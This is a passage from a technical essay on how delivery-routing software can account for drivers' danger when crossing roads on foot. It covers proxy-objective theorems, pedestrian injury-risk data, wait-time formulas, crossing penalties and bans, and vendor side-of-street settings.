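Records of completed work may also leave out the worst results. The competition's final scoring used only routes without undelivered packages. If a car had hit a driver halfway through a shift, some packages would probably have gone undelivered and the route would have been excluded, leaving routes whose crossings had ended safely. This too is an inference from the selection rule, since the published data do not record injuries.

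### A theorem about what an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about what happens when an optimiser's goal omits something people care about. The paper describes the state of the world by *L* attributes, such as wealth or health, and assumes that people value more of each. The optimiser receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of these attributes. Past a certain point, a constraint means that more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

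Their first theorem states that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would improve the score, so the optimiser would not have finished.

That result alone does not show that people end up worse off, since they may gain more from the attributes in the proxy than they lose. The second theorem gives conditions under which the losses exceed the gains. It requires that, for every level of value *u*, however low, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and that people value at *u* or more is compact. Here, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. If this condition holds and an omitted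 attribute can fall low enough, continued optimisation will eventually push the true value down to a given *u* or below.

For delivery routes, the proxy could include time saved and omit the driver's safety. Several of the theorem's assumptions fail when a route has a limited number of crossings, so the theorem does not predict that software which counts only time will make routes as dangerous as possible.

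The attributes in the theorem vary continuously, so the optimiser can always give up a little more of one, but the software has to choose between whole routes, with either six crossings or none. The theorem also assumes that giving up some of an omitted attribute always makes room for more of another, but on a road, extra danger often saves no time. A seventh crossing would add 14 seconds, so software that counts only time would reject it. If the van could turn round in ten seconds, the same software would choose the route with no crossings, even though it had no information about safety.

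The theorem's requirement that an omitted attribute can fall low enough is also doubtful for routes. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, criticises the theorem on this point. In one example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but an optimiser increases only happiness. If both start at 3, their total falls from 6 to about 4.25 by the time beauty reaches its lower bound of zero. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty reaches zero before its loss outweighs the gain in happiness.

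The number of parcels also limits the number of crossings. In the example, even a driver who makes a separate trip for each parcel crosses only six times. But the harm can still be large, because a single collision can kill the driver. A fleet can also repeat the choice to cross wherever it saves a minute.

Neth argues that a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance, explains more cases. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and if any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one, whatever else improved. This is plausibly true of drivers' safety, since few people would accept the most dangerous possible routes in return for faster parcels. But his argument still relies on the first theorem to show that the optimiser will reach that minimum, and software choosing between a few whole routes may never reach it.

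A newer theorem fits delivery routes better and covers the case where danger has some weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. The attributes need not vary continuously, so the result can apply to a choice between two routes. It concerns outcomes that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. If people place a low value on one of these outcomes, some proxy that counts every attribute will still lead to it.

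Both plans in the worked example are outcomes of this kind, because one is faster and the other has fewer crossings. Someone who thinks avoiding each crossing is worth at least 20 seconds would turn the van round, since the plan with six crossings would then count as at least 204 seconds, against 150 for turning round. Software that adds only ten seconds per crossing also takes both time and crossings into account, but it would choose the plan with six crossings.

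The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and Cross and colleagues say they have not estimated how likely one is to arise. Reassuringly, a proxy that gives any weight to both time and safety will never choose a route that is both slower and more dangerous than another available one.

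## Measuring the danger of crossing a road on foot

Software that gives danger some weight needs a number for it. One way to get that number is to multiply three quantities:

risk = exposure × chance of being hit × severity of the injury

Exposure is how often, and for how long, the driver is where traffic could hit them. The chance of being hit is the probability of a collision per unit of exposure, such as one crossing. If severity is measured as the probability that a collision kills the driver, multiplying the three gives the expected number of deaths.

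A count of crossings is only a rough measure of exposure to traffic, because a driver takes longer to cross a wide road than a narrow one. It also leaves out the chance of being hit and the severity of the injury.

### Speed and injury

Severity is easier to estimate than the chance of a collision, because researchers need to study only the people who were hit. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) used data from federal crash investigations on 422 people aged 15 or over who were hit in six American cities between 1994 and 1998. Tefft wrote it for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to American motoring clubs. Severe injuries were more common in the sample than nationally, so he weighted it to match national figures. He then modelled the risk of death at each impact speed, adjusting for the pedestrian's age and build and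 the type of vehicle.

In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety repeated the analysis with newer vehicles, using 202 crashes, most of them in Michigan between 2015 and 2022. The table gives the impact speed, in miles per hour, at which each analysis estimates a given risk of death. It includes the revised estimates from the journal version of Tefft's study, *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013).

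| Risk of death | Tefft, 2011 report | 2013 journal version | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| 25% | 32 | 32.5 | 36.8 |
| 50% | 42 | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| 75% | 50 | 48.0 | 47.9 |
| 90% | 58 | 54.6 | 53.4 |

Monfort and Mueller's newer study estimates a lower risk of death than Tefft's on slow roads and almost the same risk on fast ones. They had expected today's larger vehicles to make collisions deadlier than in the 1990s. They suggest that this change may not have shown up because Tefft's sample had a higher proportion of pickup trucks than theirs and also included cargo vans.

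The difference matters when software compares a slow road with a fast one. Tefft puts a struck pedestrian's risk of death at about 12% at 25 mph and 75% at 50 mph, a sixfold increase. For an average pedestrian and vehicle in their sample, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives about 3% and 80%, roughly a thirtyfold increase. If the chance of being hit is the same at every crossing, two crossings at 50 mph carry about twice the risk of death of six crossings at 25 mph on Tefft's figures, and about ten times the risk on Monfort and Mueller's. Software that only counted crossings would choose the fast road, although it is more dangerous on both sets of figures.

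Neither study has much data for highways. Of the 422 pedestrians in Tefft's study, only 30 were hit at 40 mph or more, and 11 of those at 50 mph or more. Monfort and Mueller warn that the crashes they studied came mainly from urban areas. National crash records support the general pattern. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the association of state highway safety offices, counts 4,170 crashes over five years that involved a pedestrian crossing an expressway, and 56.7% of them were fatal. By comparison, 1.1% of crashes in which the vehicle was turning were fatal.

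Pedestrians can be badly injured even on slow roads. Monfort and Mueller estimate that the risk of at least a serious injury to a pedestrian hit by a vehicle reaches 10% at 15 mph. The risk also depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. At 35 mph, it is about 52% when the front end is as high as the median car's in their sample and 91% when it is as high as the median pickup's.

All these figures use the speed at impact, while a map normally gives the speed limit. A motorist who brakes before the collision will hit the driver on foot at a lower speed, and one who is speeding may hit them at a higher speed. Automatic emergency braking could reduce some impact speeds, but Monfort and Mueller cite research that found pedestrian-detection systems ineffective on roads with limits of 50 mph or more.

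### The chance of being hit

To estimate the chance of a collision, researchers also have to count the crossings that ended safely. The Federal Highway Administration, the American agency that oversees federal road programmes, did this in *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations*, a study of places where no signal or stop sign controls the traffic. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the researchers chose 2,000 sites without knowing their crash history, collected an average of five years of crash records for each, and estimated how many pedestrians and vehicles used each site daily.

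The study's model predicts 0.03 collisions in five years (95% range 0.02 to 0.05) at an unmarked crossing on a two-lane road with 50 pedestrians and 2,000 vehicles a day. Fifty people a day make about 91,000 crossings in five years, so that is roughly one collision per three million crossings.

A single driver could cross such a road for an entire career without being hit, but a fleet makes far more crossings. If 850 stops a day each required six crossings, as in the earlier illustration of one Amazon driver in a hundred, the drivers would make about 1.9 million crossings a year. At one collision per three million crossings, vehicles would hit about three drivers every five years. This figure is only illustrative, because the collision rate comes from a two-lane road with light traffic, and the chance on a four-lane highway could be much higher.

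The same part of the model predicts slightly more collisions at marked crossings than at unmarked ones (0.04 at the same volumes). But the ranges overlap, and the researchers compared different sites instead of painting some and measuring the change. The figures therefore don't show that paint makes a crossing more dangerous, but they also give a routing company no reason to assume a painted crosswalk is safe.

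#### Road layout and sight distance

*Guide for Improving Pedestrian Safety at Uncontrolled Crossing Locations* (Blackburn, Zegeer and Brookshire, 2018) reports that crossings without signals or stop signs have higher pedestrian crash rates than those with them. Written for the US Federal Highway Administration, it helps road agencies choose improvements, such as refuge islands and flashing beacons, according to a road's speed limit, daily traffic and number of lanes. Each extra lane keeps a pedestrian in the road for longer, and a car that stops in one lane can hide a moving car in the next.

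These criteria would be a reasonable starting point for routing software, but the speed categories are too broad for estimating injuries. The inventory form in FHWA's *Field Guide for Selecting Countermeasures at Uncontrolled Pedestrian Crossing Locations* (2022) has three, and the highest is 40 mph or more. Tefft estimates that 45% of pedestrians die when hit at 40 mph and 75% at 50 mph, but software that copied the form would put roads with those speeds in the same category.

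The guide also covers places where a sidewalk or designated walkway meets the road. A delivery driver who walks straight from one front door to another may cross where motorists have no reason to expect anyone.

Sight distance is how far along the road the driver and approaching motorists can see each other. In the worked example, a driver needs 14 seconds to walk across 48 feet. In that time plus a three-second margin, a car travelling at 50 mph covers about 1,230 feet. A driver who cannot see that far because of a bend, a hill or the parked van cannot be sure of finishing before a car arrives. At 25 mph, half the distance would be enough. The Kansas Department of Transportation (KDOT) advises against marking a crosswalk where sight distance is poor unless engineers add suitable design features or traffic controls.

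#### Darkness

*Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in American traffic crashes in 2024. Of those deaths, 76% happened in the dark and 20% in daylight, while 73% happened away from intersections and 18% at them. Jackson and colleagues project that total deaths fell by 7% in 2025, but the breakdown by light and location is available only up to 2024.

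A large share of deaths does not by itself show a high risk per crossing. If a quarter of all crossings took place in the dark, NHTSA's figures would make each one about nine times as deadly as a crossing at other times. If half did, each would be about three times as deadly. Nobody can say which is closer because the United States has no good national figures for how far people walk, as Jackson and colleagues note. The same problem affects comparisons between intersections and other places to cross.

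Alcohol also makes the comparison harder. NHTSA estimates that in 27% of fatal pedestrian crashes, the pedestrian who died had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit for driving in most states. Many of those people were presumably out late at night, when drivers deliver few parcels.

NHTSA's seasonal figures are more useful for deliveries. In winter, 33% of pedestrian deaths happened between 6 and 9 p.m., compared with 11% in summer, when much of that period is still light. These are shares of each season's deaths and don't account for how many people were walking. Still, they suggest that a stop at 7 p.m. may be considerably more dangerous in December than in June.

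### How long a careful driver would wait

The worked example left out the time a driver waits for a gap in traffic. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard American reference for traffic engineers, gives a formula for the mean wait when vehicles arrive at random and do not stop for pedestrians:

d = (exp(vt) − vt − 1) / v

Here *d* is the mean wait in seconds, *v* is the number of vehicles per second, and *t* is the shortest gap, in seconds, that the pedestrian will accept.

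In random traffic, the chance that a gap lasts longer than *t* is exp(−vt), so the pedestrian lets exp(vt) − 1 gaps pass, on average, before a long enough one arrives. Each gap that is too short lasts an average of 1/v − t/(exp(vt) − 1) seconds. Multiplying the number of short gaps by their average length gives the formula.

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles an hour use the 48-foot road in the example, half of them in each direction. The driver walks at 3.5 feet a second and wants three seconds to spare:

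v = 1,000 ÷ 3,600 = 0.278 vehicles per second

t = 48 ÷ 3.5 + 3 = 16.7 seconds

d ≈ 353 seconds

Only about one gap in 104 is long enough to cross in, so the driver waits nearly six minutes on average. Halving the traffic to 500 vehicles an hour cuts the wait to about 49 seconds, because the wait grows roughly exponentially with traffic.

A central refuge, an island where a pedestrian can stand between the two directions of traffic, has an even larger effect because the driver needs a gap in only one direction at a time. Each half of the road is 24 feet wide and carries 500 vehicles an hour, so the required gap is 9.9 seconds and the mean wait is about 11 seconds per half, or about 23 seconds in total.

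The load a driver carries also changes the result. If a heavy parcel slowed the driver to three feet a second, the mean wait without a refuge would almost double, to about 683 seconds, and the driver would spend longer in the road. A large box could hide part of the road from view, and a driver with both arms full may find it harder to recover from a stumble. A driver who needs several trips has to wait before each crossing.

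Real waits can be shorter than the formula predicts. Traffic signals release vehicles in groups, which leaves longer gaps between the groups than random arrivals would, and some motorists stop to let pedestrians cross. At a signalised crossing, the wait depends mainly on the signal's timing, so the formula does not apply.

Few people would stand beside a road for six minutes with a parcel, and a driver could greatly shorten that wait by running and accepting a shorter gap. A driver who ran at eight feet a second would need a nine-second gap and wait about 31 seconds. If the driver also gave up the three-second margin, the average wait would fall below ten seconds.

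### Adding the wait to the route plan

In the worked example, crossing on foot took 84 seconds in total and turning the van round took 150. The next table adds the mean wait to each of the six crossings and compares the result with a 600-second detour, which a van might need on a highway with few places to turn.

| Conditions | Mean wait per crossing | Total for six crossings | Quicker than a 150-second detour? | Quicker than a 600-second detour? |
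|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait left out of the plan | 0 seconds | 84 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 vehicles an hour, no refuge | 353 seconds | About 2,200 seconds | No | No |
| 1,000 vehicles an hour, central refuge | 23 seconds | About 219 seconds | No | Yes |
| 100 vehicles an hour, no refuge | 5 seconds | About 110 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 vehicles an hour, no refuge, driver runs and leaves no margin | 9 seconds | About 93 seconds | Yes | Yes |

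Software that counted the time a careful driver waits to cross would therefore reject crossing the busy road where there is no refuge, even if it minimised only time. Where there is a refuge, it would still tell the driver to turn the van round if that took 150 seconds, but it would send the driver across on foot to avoid a ten-minute detour.

Some dangerous crossings would remain because the formula leaves out vehicle speed. A road with 100 vehicles an hour has the same predicted wait whether they travel at 25 mph or 50. A quiet rural highway can therefore have a short predicted wait even though a collision there would probably be fatal. Mike, the Florida driver, considered small two-lane highways like this the most dangerous.

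As the last row shows, waiting times measured from drivers who ran would distort the plan in the same way as their service times. A planner who wants to use waiting time to discourage such crossings should calculate it for a driver who walks and leaves a margin.

### Where the data could come from

Road agencies already have lists of what to record when they assess a crossing. Guidelines for FDOT, Florida's transport department, cover the distance to established crossings, daily traffic, the posted speed limit, the road's layout and nearby crash records. An evaluation procedure from LRRB, Minnesota's Local Road Research Board, adds sight distance and the expected wait. A routing company could obtain much of this data, though its quality would vary.

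Digital maps can supply speed limits, lane counts, medians, signals and marked crossings, where mapmakers have recorded them. A median on a map may be a raised island or a strip of paint, and only the island gives a pedestrian much protection. Elevation data and the shape of the road can help estimate sight distance, but they don't show hedges or parked trucks.

Live traffic feeds are better at showing how fast vehicles are moving than how many there are. Actual speed can differ from the limit, so it is useful for estimating how severe a crash would be. The waiting-time formula depends on the number of vehicles, which a company could take from government counts. These counts usually give a daily average, but traffic at 5 p.m. can be several times heavier than at noon or midnight. Dividing the daily figure by 24 would therefore understate the wait at rush hour.

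The company can get some of the missing data from its own fleet. GPS records from vans and phones may show where drivers park, which side of the road they deliver to and how long they wait at the kerb. The company also knows the weight of many parcels and can calculate whether a stop is planned for after sunset. But the fleet cannot quickly supply a reliable collision rate. If the true rate were one collision in three million crossings, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in that many crossings.

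#### When data are missing

Software should never treat missing data as evidence that a road is safe. If it reads a missing traffic count as zero, the formula gives a waiting time of zero, and a road with no count looks the quickest to cross.

A better method is to estimate a road's missing speed from similar roads, matched by type, number of lanes and whether they run through a town or open country. The software should calculate the risk at each speed and then average the risks, because averaging the speeds first can hide much of the danger. Suppose half of the similar roads have traffic at 25 mph and half at 50 mph. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a risk of death of about 25% at the average speed of 37.5 mph, but the average of the risks at 25 and 50 mph is about 41%.

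Such an estimate works best where the possible values are close together. If a road could be either a quiet lane or a highway, the software could keep the two sides in separate stops until somebody checks which it is. This may send a van on a needless detour, but that is usually a smaller mistake than sending a driver across a highway on foot.

### From the public to delivery drivers

NHTSA counts anyone on foot as a pedestrian, so the national figures should include delivery drivers hit by a vehicle while walking. Its fact sheet breaks down deaths by age, sex, alcohol and other factors, but not by occupation. The figures exclude crashes on private property that the public does not regularly use for transport, such as some driveways.

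Delivery drivers differ from the general public in ways that could raise or lower their risk. They are adults of working age, and most are presumably sober. Tefft found that a 70-year-old pedestrian had about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit by a vehicle travelling 10.4 mph faster, so an average for the whole population may overstate the danger to a younger delivery driver. But delivery drivers cross many times a day, carrying parcels and working to a schedule, often from behind a large van that blocks the view.

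The age difference affects severity, and a company could adjust for it with the published models. The other differences mostly affect the chance of being hit, and the public data are not enough to tell whether they raise or lower it overall. The severity estimates are therefore easier to apply to delivery drivers than the collision rates. A company can be fairly confident that a collision on a 50 mph road is much more likely to kill a driver than one on a 25 mph road, but it should be much less confident that its drivers face any specific collision rate taken from the general public, such as one in three million crossings.

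## Forbidding dangerous crossings or adding a cost for them

Software that can identify a dangerous road can discourage crossings on foot with a penalty or forbid them with a constraint. The two methods often produce the same plan, but they differ where avoiding a crossing takes a lot of time, as it can on a rural highway with few places to turn.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the worked example, the driver has three parcels for the far side of the road. Crossing six times takes 84 seconds, and turning the van round takes 150. If the software adds a penalty of *p* seconds for each crossing, it will turn the van round when:

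84 + 6*p* > 150, so *p* > 11

If the nearest turning place is further away and turning round takes 600 seconds, the penalty has to be much larger:

84 + 6*p* > 600, so *p* > 86

A penalty of 30 seconds would therefore keep the driver from crossing the first road but not the second, even if the traffic on both is equally dangerous. In general, the penalty has to satisfy:

*p* > (time to turn round − time to cross on foot) ÷ number of crossings

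The penalty needed depends on the number of crossings as much as on the length of the detour. A driver who can carry all three parcels at once crosses only twice, in 28 seconds, so the software will choose even the short detour only if the penalty is above 61 seconds. The 30-second penalty would remove six crossings from one stop and leave two at the next. Two crossings are less dangerous than six, so this may be what the planner wants. But a planner who tested the penalty only on stops with heavy loads could wrongly conclude that it prevents all crossings of that road.

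One way to choose the penalty is to start from the risk and convert it into seconds:

penalty = chance of death per crossing × value of preventing a death ÷ cost of one second of delivery time

Suppose a company values preventing a death at $12 million, and a van with its driver costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second. Tefft estimates that 75% of pedestrians die when hit at 50 mph, so with one collision in three million crossings, the penalty is 300 seconds per crossing. At 25 mph, where his estimate is 12%, the penalty falls to 48 seconds. With the 300-second penalty, the software would turn the van round in both versions of the example, and would add a detour of up to 31 minutes to avoid six crossings.

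These figures are illustrative. The collision rate comes from lightly used two-lane roads, and the formula leaves out nonfatal injuries, so the penalty for a busy highway should probably be higher. The same formula can be used to calculate the value of life that a penalty implies. On these assumptions, a company that sets the penalty at ten seconds for a 50 mph road values a driver's life at $400,000.

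Planners also need to test a penalty on real routes, because its effect depends on the streets. Van der Helm (2026) did this in *Optimisation of Residential Waste Collection*, though her goal was to make bin lorries' routes tidier and easier for drivers to follow. She added measures of tidiness to travel time and varied their weight. Very small weights gave inconsistent improvements, while large ones added a lot of travel time for little further gain. She concludes that the weights need careful calibration before they are used on other street networks. Similarly, a crossing penalty tuned in a dense city could be too small in the countryside, where detours are longer.

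### When a ban leaves no acceptable route

A ban on the crossing works whether turning round takes 150 seconds or 600, so nobody has to choose a time penalty. Somebody still has to decide which roads the ban covers. The remaining routes may also be too long, or there may be no legal route that reaches the address from the correct side of the road.

Suppose a route with the six crossings takes 9 hours 55 minutes of a ten-hour shift. The ten-minute alternative makes the route 516 seconds longer, so it overruns the shift by 3 minutes 36 seconds. Google's Route Optimization service lets users set a hard limit on a route's duration, a soft limit, or both. If ten hours is a hard limit, the software has to move a stop to another van or leave it out. If ten hours is a soft limit with a charge of $60 for each extra hour, the overrun adds $3.60 to the cost of the plan, and a hard limit of 10 hours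 15 minutes can still prevent a much longer day. Google also offers a charge that grows with the square of the overrun. Two vans that each run ten minutes late then cost less than one that runs twenty minutes late, so the charge favors spreading the extra work across vans.

The planner should relax other limits before the ban on crossing. The cheapest solution is often to give the address to a van that already drives along the far side. If no van does, the planner can look for a crossing with signals close enough for the driver to use, and include the full walk in the service time. Otherwise, the driver needs fewer parcels or paid extra time. As a last resort, the company can hold the parcel for another day or offer the customer a collection point.

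The software should report any address it cannot serve under the rules, rather than quietly drop the ban to complete the plan. Esri, which makes the ArcGIS mapping software, does this with delivery times. Its routing service lets a planner set the maximum lateness for each order and returns an error if the route would exceed it. A similar error for a dangerous crossing would let a dispatcher arrange something else. If the dispatcher allowed the crossing anyway, the company would at least have a record of who overrode the ban.

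### Deutsche Post's model of 2006

Fifteen years before Vice's investigation, *Solution of Real-World Postman Problems* (Irnich and Drexl, 2006) presented a delivery model that included road crossings. Irnich and Drexl developed the model with Deutsche Post, whose 72,000 postal workers served 54,000 districts in Germany six days a week, on foot, by bicycle or by car.

Their model divides streets into four classes:

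- Streets where the postal worker has nothing to deliver but may pass through.
- Streets with houses on one side.
- Streets with houses on both sides, where each side needs its own pass.
- Streets with houses on both sides, where the worker may make separate passes or a single zigzag delivery.

Putting a busy road in the third class bans zigzag delivery there, while putting it in the fourth lets the software choose whether to zigzag. A street in the fourth class can have up to eight costs, one in each direction for serving one side, serving the other side, zigzagging, and passing through without delivering.

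A separate set of costs covers movements from one street to the next. The model records whether the worker is on the left or right side of each street, so it can charge more for a move that ends on the opposite side. According to Irnich and Drexl, this makes it possible to favour tours that do not cross main roads too often, to make the work "faster and safer for the postman". An infinite cost forbids a movement completely. The same model can therefore use either a penalty or a constraint, and the total to minimise is:

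tour cost = sum of the costs of the streets + sum of the costs of moving between them

#### Turning the streets into a list of points

Irnich and Drexl solve the problem by converting it in three steps into an asymmetric travelling salesperson problem, in which the cost of a trip may depend on its direction.

First, each side of a street that needs a delivery becomes two points, one at each end. A link joins them in each direction, and its cost is the cost of serving that side minus a very large number, *M*. Because *M* is so large, the tour with the lowest total cost includes one of these links for every side, so the worker serves them all.

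Second, the software links points that belong to different deliveries. It gives each link the weight of the lowest-weight path between its two points, including any penalties for turning or crossing. Links between houses on opposite sides of a main road therefore already include the crossing penalty.

Third, the software adds the option to zigzag. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the costs of serving the two sides separately, *c*₃ the cost of zigzagging, and *d* the cost of returning to the start of the street after serving the first side. The link from the first side to the second costs whichever is smaller:

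*c*₃ − *c*₁ − *c*₂ or *d*

If the first is smaller, the costs of the two sides add up to exactly *c*₃, so the tour includes a zigzag. If the second is smaller, the worker serves one side, walks back and serves the other.

Suppose serving each side takes 60 seconds, zigzagging takes 140 and walking back takes 40, and the worker has to leave from the far end of the street. The zigzag link adds 20 seconds to the time for serving both sides, while walking back would add 40, so the software chooses to zigzag and the street takes 140 seconds instead of 160. If the planner adds a total of 30 seconds in penalties for the crossings, *c*₃ rises to 170 and the software chooses separate passes. The example also illustrates Irnich's (2005) finding that allowing zigzags can improve a route even when zigzagging takes at least as long as serving the two sides separately.

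Like many optimisation programs, this one enforces some of its rules through large penalties. If the solver finds only a poor solution, the tour may still include a forbidden link. This happened in seven of the 1,236 test cases when Irnich and Drexl used Linkern, a freely available solver, while their own method always ended with a valid tour. A company that bans crossings in this way should therefore check every finished route for forbidden crossings.

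#### What the tests measured

The 1,236 cases came from 56 postal districts in Aachen, with different depots, means of transport and weights on turns. The total cost of Linkern's tours was on average 4.2% higher than that of the best tours the new method found, and 29.8% higher in the worst case, although Linkern did better in two cases. The new method's average computing time ranged from under a second to 206 seconds, depending on how long it was set to search. One of the middle settings found the best known tour in about 95% of cases.

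The tests show that software can handle crossings, zigzags and turns together on routes of a realistic size. Every test minimised working time, and the penalties for turns were estimates of how long the turns took, so the results do not measure how many dangerous crossings the model prevented. The researchers also had no validated estimate of how long a zigzag takes. They assumed that it took as long as two separate services for workers on foot or on bicycles, and 2.5 times as long for cars.

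The model also adds no penalty for crossing any street where it allows a zigzag. If someone mistakenly classifies a fast road as one of these streets, the software won't penalize crossing it either.

Later research also considered the time of day. In *Solving, Generating, and Modeling Arc Routing Problems*, Lum (2017) studied vehicles that can zigzag on some streets within set time windows. A delivery company could similarly forbid crossings on a commuter road at rush hour and allow them on a Sunday morning.

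### Eight bins on a Berlin boulevard

*Optimize routes with side-of-street preferences*, a guide from the digital mapping company HERE, compares two plans for a rubbish truck collecting eight bins along a divided boulevard in Berlin, with four on each side. The first plan minimises cost without considering which side each bin is on. In the second, each bin has a "hint" that identifies its side of the street, and a setting requires the truck to collect it from that side.

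| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of side between consecutive bins | 4 | 1 |
| Distance | 1,098 metres | 1,500 metres |
| Driving time | 118 seconds | 261 seconds |
| Total time | 2,518 seconds | 2,661 seconds |
| Total cost | 112.81 | 113.60 |

With the hints, the truck collects all four bins on the east side, turns round, then collects the four on the west side. The total time rises by 143 seconds, or about 6%. HERE reports that the cost rises by less than one unit, but each total cost includes a fixed charge of 100 units for using the truck. Excluding that charge, the cost also rises by about 6%.

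All 143 extra seconds are spent driving from the last bin on the east side to the one almost opposite it. Both plans go directly between these bins, but the plan without hints allows six seconds for the move and the plan with hints allows 149. The rest of the driving takes 112 seconds in both. The extra time therefore depends heavily on where the truck can turn. Same-side service might add very little time on a road with a gap in the median nearby, but on a highway with no exit for miles it could add much more than in Berlin.

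The comparison may also underestimate how long the first plan would take. Both plans allow 300 seconds per bin, whichever side the truck stops on, but a worker would presumably need longer if they had to wait for a gap in traffic and wheel a full bin across the boulevard.

A penalty could have produced the safer plan too. The two plans differ by three changes of side, so a penalty equal to the cost of about 53 seconds for each change would give the safer plan the lower total cost. HERE describes safety as "dramatically improved", but the example includes no traffic counts or estimates of risk. It shows that the setting changes the route on one street and how much time the change adds.

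### What the side-of-street settings control

Several companies sell routing software with a side-of-street setting. The names of these settings don't reliably indicate how strict they are. For example, HERE calls its setting a hint, but one version of it is a constraint.

| Company | Setting | Effect on the vehicle | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERE | Hint set to "always" | Must use the chosen side on every type of road | Only for stops with a hint |
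| HERE | Hint set to "onlyIfDivided" | Must use the chosen side on divided roads | Only for stops with a hint |
| Google | side_of_road | Has a preference for stopping on the chosen side | Only if the user switches it on |
| Esri | Right or left side of vehicle | Must arrive and leave with the address on the chosen side, with no U-turn there | For orders with this value |
| Esri | No U-turn | Must leave in the direction it arrived, with the address on either side | For orders with this value |
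| PTV | matchSideOfStreet | May not arrive on the opposite side | Only for locations where the user switches it on |

The entry for PTV, a logistics software company, comes from *Arrive on the correct side of street*. In it, Frank, a PTV product owner, gives busy roads as a reason to use the setting.

All these settings control how the vehicle approaches a stop, not where the driver walks after parking. A van can therefore obey the setting while the driver still crosses the road on foot within a grouped stop. Google notes that its setting doesn't work for walking routes.

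HERE requires all jobs with the same coordinates to have the same side-of-street hint. If a company enters a grouped stop by giving every address the coordinates of the parking place, it cannot tell the software that some of the houses are across the road, and this problem is easy to miss. The company would have to enter each address at its own position and let the software work out the sides before forming the group.

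Esri's settings are also easy to misread. "Right side of vehicle" refers to the side of the van, not a fixed side of the street, so the kerb the van can serve depends on its direction of travel. Where people drive on the right, this setting prevents the van from stopping with a lane of traffic between it and the address. Esri recommends "left side of vehicle" for the same purpose in countries that drive on the left, such as the United Kingdom. The "no U-turn" setting, like Google's U-turn avoidance, still allows the van to stop across the road from the address.

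A company that chooses the kerb when it plans a route may have to set it again in the driver's navigation app. Google's navigation software for Android, for example, has a separate side-of-road preference.

### School buses and rules set by policy

Governments can rule out crossings for school buses instead of leaving the decision to route planners. Ohio's traffic code (section 4511.75) requires school buses on divided highways, or highways with four or more lanes, to pick up and drop off children on the side where they live, even if having them cross would allow a shorter route.

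To put the rule into a planning model, let *x* be 1 if a pupil uses a particular stop and 0 if not. For every stop that would require the pupil to cross a road covered by the rule, the planner fixes:

*x* = 0

The bus also has to reach the permitted stop from the correct direction. Esri's "right side of vehicle" setting, which Esri says is typically used for buses, controls which side of the road the bus arrives on. A separate condition has to determine which stop the child walks to. Without it, a model could bring the bus to the correct kerb and still assign it a child from across the highway.

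Delivery software could treat packages the same way, adding an address to a group only if the driver can reach it without crossing a listed road. A company could adopt this rule without waiting for a law. UPS's practice of serving one side of a road at a time is a simple version of it.

Copying the Ohio rule exactly would not be enough for a delivery company, because the rule does not cover undivided two-lane highways, whatever their speed limit. On those roads, traffic in both directions has to stop while children get on or off a school bus, which gives them some protection as they cross, but drivers don't have to stop for a parcel van. A rule for delivery drivers would need to cover fast two-lane roads too, perhaps by banning crossings without a signal on roads above a certain speed limit.

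### Why a crossing can remain after the rule is in place

A side-of-street rule can fail because of the data it uses, the step at which the software applies it, or how the driver responds, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

#### The map is wrong

If the map's speed limit for a road is too low, a ban on crossing fast roads may not apply, and a penalty based on speed will be too small. HERE's "onlyIfDivided" setting also depends on the map, since it applies only where the map shows lanes divided by painted lines or a physical barrier. It does not depend on speed, so it could apply to a slow boulevard but not to a fast country road with no centre line.

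The "always" setting avoids this problem because it treats every road alike, but it still depends on data showing which side of the road each address is on. In an exchange on Esri Community, Esri's user forum, someone had placed delivery points exactly on the centre line of the road. A point there does not indicate a side, so the user has to supply it separately. Where the road layout is complicated, HERE suggests moving the point that marks the preferred side 10 to 20 metres away from the street.

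Some map errors will remain, as Amazon warns its British freelance drivers, so a cautious company would apply the ban to any road whose speed it has not confirmed. In the worked example, a needless ban adds only 66 seconds.

#### The software groups the addresses first

A rule that takes effect after the software has formed the groups comes too late, so the ban has to apply during grouping.

Software can forbid or discourage dangerous crossings by changing its table of walking times. For two addresses on opposite sides of a dangerous road, it can replace the time to walk straight across with the time to walk by way of an approved crossing, or make the time infinite if there isn't one. The grouping step can then use the same formula as before. The software may keep the addresses together and plan the longer walk if an approved crossing is nearby, but it has to make separate stops if there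 is none.

Forbidding or penalizing a crossing in the table of walking times works only if the software uses those times to group addresses. If it groups them by straight-line distance, it will ignore the table and need an explicit rule that no group may include addresses on both sides of the road.

#### The new turn is dangerous

Preventing a crossing on foot can add a turn across traffic to the route. In the example, the van turns round on a road with a 50 mph speed limit. If the driver makes a U-turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, the new route may be more dangerous than the old one.

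Esri's side-of-vehicle settings prohibit a U-turn at the address, and its general policy allows U-turns by default only at intersections and dead ends. These rules keep the software from planning a U-turn in the middle of a fast road, but a U-turn at an intersection may still mean crossing several lanes.

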